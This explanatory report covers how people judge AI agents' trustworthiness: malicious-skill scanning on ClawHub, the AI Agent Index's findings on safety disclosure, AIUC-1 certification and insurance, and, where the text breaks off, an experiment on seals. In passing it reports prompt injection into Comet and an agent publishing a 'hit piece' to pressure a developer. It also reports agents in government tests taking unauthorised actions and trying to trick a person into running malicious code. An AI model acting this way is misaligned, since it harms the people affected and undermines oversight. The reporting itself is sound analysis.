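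Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages that had been on ClawHub at any time, most of which ClawHub had already removed. Twelve accounts published the packages, and two of those accounts published 90% of them. Li and colleagues give 1,184 as the size of ClawHavoc, but Antiy's figure covers every malicious package it found, whoever was behind it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined much the same history as Antiy and found 76 malicious skills, because they counted only those a person had confirmed. They did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum.

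Counts of malicious skills also depend on whether copies are included. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, started with 703 supposedly malicious skills that other researchers had gathered from public marketplaces. Only 193 remained after they removed duplicates, and they confirmed 148 of these by hand. Duplicate listings add to a user's chance of encountering a malicious skill, but not to the number of different attacks.

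### From upload to verdict

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, responded to ClawHavoc by adding a report button. ClawHub automatically hides any skill that three different users report. This is quick, but someone with three accounts could presumably hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

By the end of May, new skills were passing through an automatic screening pipeline, described in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

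1. The publisher uploads the skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. VirusTotal compares the files and web addresses with known threats. A static analyser looks for risky patterns in the code and text without running anything. SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, uses rules and an AI model to judge what the instructions would let an agent do.
3. A component called ClawScan gives the three results to an AI model, along with information about the skill's origin and any earlier moderation. For 99.6% of skills the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It returns one verdict (clean, suspicious or malicious) and a level of confidence.
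4. ClawScan produces a skill card, a document about what the skill does, where it comes from and what risks it carries. The idea comes from the model cards that developers publish about AI models. Unlike an Agent Card, it is not the owner's own statement.
5. ClawHub would sign the result, so that users' software could detect later changes to the files. This step was still a proposal.

The pipeline catches many malicious skills, but not all of them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan did most of the screening. It found five malicious skills that users could still download. ClawHub deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. ClawHub announced its partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June.

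### Three scanners and 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills from a snapshot taken on 31 May. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of them, the static analyser 6.57% and SkillSpector 48.71%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

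VirusTotal and the static analyser both flagged 6.5% of the skills that at least one of them flagged. The equivalent figure was 9.4% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 10.4% for the static analyser and SkillSpector.

The 10.4% overlap is less striking than it looks because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analyser only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434, the overlap would have been 13.5%. The 81.9% also reflects how many skills SkillSpector flagged, since it accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. VirusTotal and the static analyser make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Their overlap could have been as high as 85% but was 6.5%. Both flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 343 expected if they had flagged skills at random.

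ClawScan rated 61.9% of skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. It uses "suspicious" to recommend reviewing a skill before trusting it, and the label covers unclear documentation and unnecessarily broad access as well as possible attacks. For each verdict, the table gives the share of skills that each scanner flagged.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analyser | SkillSpector | No scanner |
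|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious skills. For 50 malicious skills that no scanner flagged, ClawScan based its verdict on the skill's origin and moderation record.

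The researchers call these labels a "silver standard" because an AI model produced them and the published data include no human judgements. Another model might set a different threshold between clean and suspicious. SkillSpector also relies partly on an AI model, so it may agree with ClawScan because the models make similar judgements. Two of the six researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind the marketplace, and four work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They conclude that a marketplace needs several layers of checks and that the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners. These conclusions favour both employers. The overlap figures do not depend on the labels.

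### Why the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what each scanner inspects. Suppose the Lisbon skill reads the family's inbox and contains no harmful code. The three scanners could then give different but correct results. VirusTotal finds no known malware, the static analyser may flag a line that reads a password from the computer's settings, and SkillSpector may warn that the skill can read every message when it needs only those from airlines.

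A skill that handles health data from a fitness tracker scored 100 on SkillSpector's risk scale, but ClawScan rated it clean because it disclosed what it did with sensitive data. A skill for controlling Roku televisions came from a known OpenClaw maintainer but was rated suspicious because it included remote controls that its description barely mentioned. Another skill openly helped agents get past websites' bot checks, and ClawScan rated it malicious, although it might not have harmed the person installing it.

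Of the 41,743 skills marked "clean", 13,633 had a warning from SkillSpector and 1,847 had a flag from VirusTotal. In each case, an AI model decided that the warning was not serious enough to withhold the badge. A user who sees only the badge can't review that decision or tell whether "clean" refers to malware, careless coding or excessive access.

But scanners that make many mistakes would also disagree, and without human judgements Koc and colleagues could not tell specialisation from error. Xiong and Zhang therefore asked two people with experience in software security to review 180 skills without seeing the scan results. The reviewers flagged a skill if it gave a definite reason for closer human review, which is a broader test than malice. Xiong and Zhang then compared these flags with those of a static analyser, a scanner based on an AI model and VirusTotal.

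The AI-based scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%. When VirusTotal flagged a skill, the reviewers agreed about half the time. The reviewers would still have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged, so the scanners miss a lot even together, and specialisation can't be the whole explanation. The 180 reviewed skills came from a pool of only 276, those whose files still exactly matched an archive from March, so the percentages may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

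### How accurate the detectors are

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, trying three AI models in each detector that uses one. They list three of the six as ClawHub's scanners: SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, and ClawHub's own rule-based engine. ClawHub's engine blocked none of the harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 caught 94.2% of the malicious skills but also blocked 22.2% of the harmless ones. The best overall result came from skill-vetter, which no marketplace in the study uses. With the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones.

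These rates mean little unless the reader knows how common malicious skills are. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught, of 100 | Harmless skills blocked, of 9,900 | Chance that a skill it passes is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | 7 | 0 | 0.93% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 86 | about 840 | 0.15% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94 | about 2,200 | 0.08% |
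| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93 | about 620 | 0.08% |

In this example, a skill has a 1% chance of being malicious before any scan. A pass from ClawHub's own engine lowers that chance only to 0.93%, while a pass from SkillSpector or skill-vetter lowers it by more than 90%. Those two scanners also raise many false alarms, and more than 95% of the skills that SkillSpector blocked would be harmless.

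Yang and colleagues collected audit results for about 84,000 skills on ClawHub, and SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them. Following this advice would rule out almost half the marketplace, and users who learn to ignore it will also ignore warnings about skills that are actually dangerous.

In 36% of the findings behind false alarms, the detector had flagged a skill for reading passwords, keys or local settings. One detector blocked a skill that made phone calls through an online service because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued the key. In about three quarters of the attacks missed by detectors using an AI model, the detector had found something wrong but rated it too mild or dismissed it. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address these errors, and its average score improved in eight of nine tests.

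Better scanning would not cost much. The most expensive combination of scanner and model tested, AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4, cost about 55 cents per skill, so checking all 85,130 skills found on ClawHub would cost around $47,000. More expensive combinations did not get better results than cheaper ones such as skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which cost about a tenth of a cent per skill.

Laboratory scores probably overstate how well detectors of malicious skills work in practice. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined public collections into a benchmark of 9,740 skills and trained three simple text classifiers on it. The classifiers scored between 0.88 and 0.93 out of 1, averaged over malicious and harmless skills, when the training and test skills came from the same collections, but only about 0.66 on skills from collections not used in training. On those unfamiliar skills,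 the strongest classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently because it had learned the style of each collection and classified anything different as malicious. Existing scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed many more malicious skills.

When deciding which skills to count as harmless, the researchers set aside 45,966 of 48,217 candidates because the evidence was too weak. A clean scan was one kind of evidence they rejected.

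A scan also covers a skill only as it stood on the day of the scan. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822 relied on at least one outside source of instructions that the source's owner could later change. A signature over the skill's own files would not cover those sources. If a marketplace discovers a problem, it can remove the listing but not the copies already installed. After the July campaign on skills.sh, the platforms took down the malicious listings within twelve hours of learning about them, but copies remained on users' computers and in other catalogues. The standard format for skills has no mechanism for recalling them.

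## What developers disclose: the AI Agent Index

ClawHub's scanners can inspect a skill because anyone can download its files. Most agents don't offer that access, so a family choosing one depends largely on what its developer has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what was public about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Of these, 23 were entirely closed source.

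### How the researchers made the Index

The researchers asked three AI systems to name the most significant agents and compared the resulting 95 candidates with other directories. To qualify, an agent had to work towards a general goal without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools, make changes on a computer and adapt to new kinds of task. It also needed some reach, which could mean 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or took part in one of several AI safety and transparency initiatives. Members of the public without programming skills had to be able to use it for general tasks.

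Thirty agents qualified for the index. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five worked mainly by operating a browser or device, and 13 were platforms that companies use to build agents for office work. Agents from small developers rarely qualified, and those developers may disclose more or less than the ones in the index.

For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields, or 1,350 in all, on the product, the company, the technology, the user's control, the agent's dealings with other people and websites, and safety. The eight safety fields covered:

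- protections against harmful actions
- confinement of the agent to a closed environment
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- results of the developer's own safety tests
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark scores
- programmes for reporting security flaws
- known incidents

Seven researchers divided the fields among themselves so that one person judged each field for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. They used only public documents, demonstrations and the products' screens, and ran no experiments. They entered "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. On 12 December 2025, they sent the developers their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and developers gave substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

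### What a family could find out

Perplexity, an AI search company, advertises its Comet browser for "planning vacations", among other things. From the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the family booking Lisbon could have learned that Comet displays a record of its actions, that the user can stop it at any time, and that Perplexity has added defences against prompt injection. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, had nevertheless found a way to inject instructions into it.

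The family could not have learned how Comet did in Perplexity's own safety tests, whether any outsider had tested it, or whether it ran in a confined environment. The AI Agent Index lists "None found" for all three. These gaps matter because the researchers never saw Comet ask for approval. They rated its autonomy at level 4 to 5 on a five-level scale, where the user of a level 5 agent can only watch.

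Comet's entry is fairly typical. The table shows how many of the 30 agents had each kind of safety information.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |

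The AI Agent Index found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, according to the index's *Further Details*.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The first version of the paper gave 198, as does the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with 92 (about 8%) of the other 1,110. A prospective buyer could therefore find out what most agents cost and do, but usually not how they had performed in a safety test.

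Staufer and colleagues count four agents with system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but elsewhere in the paper they say that only ChatGPT Agent and the Google system have a card of their own. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. However, its entries for risks, internal results, outside testing and benchmarks all refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model. That card has a section on misuse of agents, but Claude Code's users can choose other Claude models.

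### Whether agents say that they are AI

The AI Agent Index states that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, but its evidence shows only that most lack documentation of their default behavior. The researchers found none for 21 of the 30 agents and did not test what those agents do. An agent that introduced itself as AI in every e-mail would be among the 21 if its developer had never written this down. Platforms for companies generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them, so a guest who writes to a hotel's agent depends on the hotel to mention that it is AI.

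Developers had documented more about how agents identify themselves to websites. Seven published both a stable user-agent string and the IP addresses their agents use, so a website could detect impostors like those DataDome sent out. Six used Chrome-like user-agent strings with home or local IP addresses, which makes their agents look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Comet's documentation gave no user-agent string, and outsiders reported that Comet used the same one as Chrome. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's defence is that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". On this view, an assistant may read any page that its user may read, and robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors to a website should avoid, does not apply. However, a shop can set terms for a human assistant who says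 who she works for, but not for software that it can't tell apart from its customers.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,000 text and 42,000 voice tests of whether conversational AI models disclose that they are AI when asked. The models often did so when simply instructed to be helpful, much less often when told to play a human character, and almost never when told to hide it. The study did not test the indexed agents, but its result is relevant to every agent built on such a model. The company that deploys an agent writes its instructions, and those can override what the model would otherwise do.

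### Why testing the model is not enough

Most of the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish safety tests. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Staufer says these tests are not sufficient because the behaviour that matters for safety comes from "the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself".

If a model has an independent 1% chance of obeying each instruction hidden in a web page, an agent that encounters 50 such instructions has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of obeying at least one. In a chatbot without tools, each failure produces only a bad answer. The damage an agent does depends on how its developer built it. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout, which gives the user a chance to notice the problem, while an agent that has a saved card and never asks for approval will complete the purchase.

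Agents with memory and loose instructions can also do things nobody requested. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), Staufer cites the software developer Scott Shambaugh, who reported that an agent had published a "hit piece" about him to pressure him into accepting its changes to a shared project. Someone claiming to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects.

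Model tests still have some value, because every agent built on an easily manipulated model inherits that weakness and evaluators need to examine only a few model families. But a company that builds an agent on HubSpot's platform combines OpenAI's model and HubSpot's software with its own settings, and none of the three companies can see everything the others contribute. Staufer concedes that testing an agent in the setting where people use it is "very hard to do".

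### What silence means

Developers have a reason to publish good safety results, so silence may mean that the results are bad or that there are none. A developer may also keep good results private because details of its defences would help attackers, or because it does not expect customers to ask. The Index may have missed some published results too, since the researchers read only English and Mandarin documents. The number of agents with known incidents rose from five to eight between versions of the paper, so the entries depend partly on how the researchers searched and classified. However, developers had a month to fill the gaps, and few did.

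Unpublished safety results were also too common to be strong evidence against any one agent. If 15 of the 30 agents are sound, and all five with published results are among them, then 10 of the 25 without published results are sound. The lack of published results therefore lowers the chance that an agent is sound from 50% to no less than 40%. It would be much stronger evidence if publication became normal. If 14 of the 15 sound agents had published results and none of the others had, only one of the 16 agents without them would be sound.

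Disclosure does not prove that an agent is safe either. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the card, and a reader can rarely repeat the work. Publishing a false result could harm a well-known company if someone exposed it, but leaving out an unflattering one carries little risk. HubSpot disclosed that outsiders had tried to break into its agent platform, but not their methods or findings. Signing a disclosure does not make it true, as *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes of signed Agent Cards.

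### The charge of safety-washing

Staufer and colleagues describe the pattern as "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish high-level principles but only selected evidence. The table above partly supports this, since 15 agents had a general safety framework behind them but only five had published results. The related complaint that developers are much more open about capabilities is true of product features, but less so of test scores. Only nine agents had capability scores, so most developers published few measurements of any kind. The term "safety-washing" also suggests that companies want to look safer than the evidence allows, and public documents alone can't establish that motive.

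The researchers promised confidentiality, so the Index includes the developers' corrections but not any arguments they made. Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant applies only to how agents behave on websites.

### What has changed since December 2025

Outside testing is the clearest addition to what developers disclose. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Both companies were already among the most open in the Index, so openness did not guarantee good behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the agents as powered by the companies' models, which means they may differ from the products that people buy. The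 results therefore only partly fill the gap in tests of Codex or Claude Code.

A second outside review, AIRQ, covered 100 agents already in use. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11% withstood a single hostile document, and the most exposed were agents that write code or operate a computer. The Index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight of its 30 agents. The two samples differ, but the contrast suggests that agents with no reported weakness have often not been tested rigorously.

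Perplexity has published more about what its agents can do. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* describes a June 2026 paper that found an agent does about 50 times as much work per session as a chatbot. Perplexity supplied the data, employed three of the four authors and made both products compared. The paper does not include the safety test information missing from Comet's entry in the Index.

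Other proposals concern what developers should disclose. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners asked for something like a nutrition label that states which tools an agent can reach, how autonomous it is, and what evidence shows that it has no more access than it needs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) would grade the evidence behind each claim by its rigour and independence, and set minimum standards that a high average score could not offset. A profile would also expire after a material change to the agent. Under this rule, safety results for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 might no longer count once a user switched to another model.

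## Certification backed by insurance: AIUC-1

The AI Agent Index found documented outside testing for only three of the 30 agents it covers. AIUC-1 is a standard that requires such testing for certification. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote the standard. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company's plan to sell standards, audits and insurance together. AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, who was Anthropic's first product hire, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. AIUC has since raised another $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

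Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE, Google Cloud and Cisco among the contributors to AIUC-1. ISO 42001, an older standard, covers how a whole organisation manages AI, while AIUC-1 covers a particular agent.

### What the standard requires

The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
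| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces text from AIUC-1. Requirement D003 covers tool calls, in which an agent uses another program, such as a payment system. Developers must have safeguards that "prevent tool calls in AI systems from executing unauthorized actions". D004 requires them to "appoint expert third-parties to evaluate tool calls" at least every three months. C010 requires testing at the same interval for harmful outputs,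 "including distressed outputs, angry responses, high-risk advice".

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a developer should have and others that it may have. For D003, a developer should limit the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its tool calls, and it may require human approval for sensitive actions. Requirement C009, that users be able to pause or stop the agent, is also optional. A certified agent could therefore issue refunds up to its cap without human approval.

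### From scoping to badge

Suppose Heron, a fictional company that sells refund agents to shops such as Kestrel Bags, wants an AIUC-1 certificate. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by the makers of a certified customer service agent, describes what a company receives at the end.

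1. Heron defines the product that the audit will cover. A company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest.
2. Heron gathers evidence, such as policies, technical documents and proof of its safeguards. AIUC looks for gaps and helps Heron close them.
3. AIUC tests the agent against simulated attacks and other difficult situations, and Heron fixes the weaknesses that this exposes.
4. An accredited auditor compares the evidence with the requirements and writes a report, which also contains the test results.
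5. AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate, valid for 12 months, with a badge that Heron can put on its website.
6. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and an auditor reviews the other controls once a year. AIUC also revises the standard itself every quarter.

Sigman says certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, while Fin reports that AIUC's own FAQ gives five to ten.

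AIUC's submission gives an example that fits Heron well, the risk that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The auditor would look for settings that restrict the agent's tools, limits on its transactions and records of its tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take forbidden actions or reach restricted data. The report would record what counted as a pass, what went wrong, how Heron fixed it and what risk remained.

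Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. Vendors can therefore choose which product to submit and how many of its tools and data flows the audit covers. Heron could certify an agent that only looks up orders, then put the badge in the footer of a website that also sells an agent that pays refunds. Kestrel could find out which agent was certified by asking for the report, as Fin advises, but a family that wants a refund for its suitcase will probably see only the badge.

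### What 5,835 tests can establish

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, has published the most detail about its testing. It reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which it says confirmed their robustness. It doesn't report how many tests the agents failed, either at first or after repairs.

If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly, each category would have about 417. An agent that passed all 417 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.7% on tests in that category, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but 417 tests are too few to establish that.

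The total also overstates how varied the tests are. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, the scenarios include many versions of the same attack, such as one hidden instruction in several languages. AI runs and analyses the tests, and people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. Vendors fix weaknesses before the final report. If AIUC checks the fixes with the same scenarios that exposed the weaknesses, a vendor could pass by blocking little more than the known attacks.

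### Who holds a certificate

Few certifications have a public date. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) gives one for Alpharun, which makes AI for sales coaching. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced ElevenLabs' certification and insurance policy together. Candebat's *Intercom achieves AIUC-1 certification* announced the certification of Intercom, the company behind Fin. The date for UiPath, which sells office automation, comes from AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki.

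| Holder | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Alpharun | 21 July 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance |
| ElevenLabs | Announced 11 February 2026 | AIUC |
| UiPath | March 2026 | AI Era |
| Intercom (Fin) | 2026 | AI Era |

Mindgard calls ElevenLabs the first company to earn the certificate, but Alpharun's certificate is dated more than six months earlier. ElevenLabs' certificate doesn't cover every agent its customers build. The company says agents on its platform start "up to 75% of the way towards certification", and that one customer certified an agent for property enquiries in four weeks.

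Since June 2026, certified companies have been able to display their status on the STAR Registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers and their security controls run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Only companies already on the registry can add the AIUC-1 mark, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a company isn't certified. Buyers can use a listing to check a badge on a company's website, since anyone could copy the image.

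Alpharun's registry entry, for example, gives buyers the version of the standard (1.0), the date and a general description of AIUC-1. It doesn't name the agent that AIUC tested or list the agent's tools, the test results or an expiry date. The Alliance also helped to develop the standard, so its listing of the certificate is not an independent endorsement.

### How insurance could make the badge informative

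A badge is informative only if unsound agents rarely get it. Kvist argues that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He points to Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of the insurance industry and tests electrical appliances, and to car insurers, who developed crash-test standards. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they gain when cars become safer.

The figures in this example are invented. Heron pays €30,000 for certification and €20,000 a year for insurance. A serious failure costs the insurer €400,000. A sound agent has a 2% chance of such a failure each year, and an unsound one has a 20% chance. The expected claims are €8,000 a year for the sound agent and €80,000 for the unsound one.

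If one company certified the agent and paid all the claims, it would expect to make €42,000 on the sound agent (30,000 + 20,000 − 8,000) and lose €30,000 on the unsound one (30,000 + 20,000 − 80,000). It would do better to turn the unsound agent away and forgo the certification fee. Customers could then read the badge as the judgement of a company with its own money at stake.

An insurer could instead charge the unsound agent a premium of €100,000 and insure it at a profit. The premium would then be a better signal than the badge, because it would differ between the two agents. Kvist expects safer agents to get better terms. But customers don't normally see the premium a vendor pays.

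### Who pays when an insured agent fails

According to Mindgard, which cites media reports, AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and signs up customers on behalf of licensed insurers, who pay the claims, and is not a licensed insurer itself. The insurers reportedly include Beazley. AIUC earns a commission on each premium and may earn more if claims are low.

This changes the calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the commission is 15% of the premium, or €3,000, and that the certifier's bonus is 10% of what the insurer has left from all its premiums after paying claims. A sound agent adds €12,000 to that amount, and an unsound one reduces it by €60,000.

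| What the certifier earns in the first year (invented figures) | Sound agent | Unsound agent |
|---|---|---|
| It pays all claims itself | €42,000 | −€30,000 |
| It earns a commission only | €33,000 | €33,000 |
| It earns a commission and a bonus | €34,200 | €27,000 |

With the bonus, the certifier prefers sound agents but still makes money on unsound ones. It would lose money by certifying an unsound agent only if its share of the insurer's result exceeded 55%. AIUC's actual contract terms could make its incentive stronger or weaker than this.

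AIUC could also lose more than one year's bonus. An insurer that paid too many claims could stop working with AIUC, which would end the insurance business and damage the certificate's reputation. Because insurers pay the claims, they have good reason to examine AIUC's tests closely. That protection applies only to insured agents, and Mindgard describes insurance as something companies may buy after certification, so a badge alone does not show that an agent is insured.

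Few details of the ElevenLabs policy are public. AIUC's announcement mentions cover for risks "such as an AI agent providing incorrect information to a customer". TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) adds that the policy covers financial loss from hallucinations (false information that an AI makes up) and data leakage, with backing from traditional insurers. The announcement credits "leading insurers" without naming them, and ElevenLabs' own account gives no premium, limit or list of exclusions. It isn't clear whether the policy would cover an agent that paid a refund to the wrong account. Neely advises company directors to ask who insures an AI vendor and what the insurer excluded.

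The policy protects companies first. If a voice agent gave the family the wrong deadline for returning its suitcase, the family would have to claim against Kestrel, and the insurance might then reimburse Kestrel or its supplier. Such claims can succeed even without special insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that a judge ordered Air Canada to honour a discount its chatbot had invented.

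Other insurers, including Munich Re and Armilla, cover AI. Armilla tests AI models before it offers cover and declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Some ordinary business policies now exclude AI entirely, which gives companies a reason to buy separate AI cover. In a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that don't mention it. PYMNTS reports that some in the industry told the Financial Times such warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

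### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Schellman (2026) describes its role as collecting evidence, reporting and giving guidance on certification. BSI, the British standards body, audits operational controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must also review code, settings and logs.

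The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares it to credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that vendors choose their auditors, who may be tempted to make audits easy to win repeat business. Outside bodies accredit the firms that issue ISO 42001 certificates, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors.

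Schellman says that it has no conflict of interest because it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. That doesn't answer the criticism of AIUC, which helps vendors close gaps, then tests the result and decides on the certificate. The requirements for testing by "third parties" don't resolve this conflict either, because AIUC, though independent of Heron, sells Heron the certificate.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This differs from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. But AIUC appears to earn commissions while others pay the claims, so "directly" is too strong. AIUC acknowledged a commercial interest in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It also warned that relying on only a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence", a risk that applies to its own scheme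 too.

The most useful evidence would be the share of applicants that fail or withdraw, before and after AIUC helps them. If every applicant eventually passes, AIUC may be good at helping vendors improve, or it may be lenient. An outside laboratory could find out which by testing a random sample of certified agents with attacks that AIUC had not used. Comparing insurance claims on certified agents with claims on similar uncertified ones would test the scheme more directly. AIUC's contracts with insurers would show how much it loses when a certified agent fails.

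None of this appears in AIUC's submission, in its announcement with ElevenLabs, or in the accounts by ElevenLabs and Schellman. Claims data will also take time to accumulate. With 50 insured agents and the example's 2% failure rate, an insurer would expect one claim a year and would see none in about 36% of years. Test results, which AIUC already collects every quarter, would be informative much sooner.

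### After an update

An agent can change considerably during a certificate's 12 months. Under requirement E004, developers must document which changes need formal approval. The standard's examples include a new model, material changes to the main instructions, added or removed guardrails, and changes that shift scores on the developer's own tests by 10% or more. C002 calls for internal testing before the developer deploys such a change, and the person who approves it works for the developer.

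Suppose AIUC tests Heron's agent on 1 March. On 2 March, Heron switches to another AI model and gives the agent a tool for sending refunds to new bank accounts. Heron's product manager tests and approves both changes. AIUC's next test may not come until 1 June, and nothing in the published requirements suspends the certificate in the meantime. For three months, Kestrel's customers could be dealing with a certified agent whose current version no outsider had tested.

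If the agent then fails the June test, Heron's certificate is at risk, but Mindgard found no public procedure for what happens next, such as a period for repairs. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers also need to check which version of the standard applied. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents, so a voice agent certified under version 1.0 may have faced a much narrower assessment.

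AIUC recommends stricter practice to banks. In its submission, it urges them to reassess an agent after changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory, retesting only the affected parts if they can show that the rest is unchanged. It also suggests recording the exact configuration assessed, the test dates, any open problems and whether the approval is still in force, possibly in a machine-readable form. If AIUC attached such a record to its own badge, the family's household agent could check whether the refund agent still had the configuration that passed.

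## Whether a seal changes what people do: the robo-advisor experiment

Even a badge as strict as AIUC-1 aims to be helps a family only if the family responds to it. Tausch and colleagues tested how people respond to such assurances using a robo-adviser, a program that gives investment advice or invests a client's money without a human adviser. They ran the experiment online with 520 people in Germany from 17 December 2024 to 6 January 2025 and registered their hypotheses in advance.

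### An imagined inheritance

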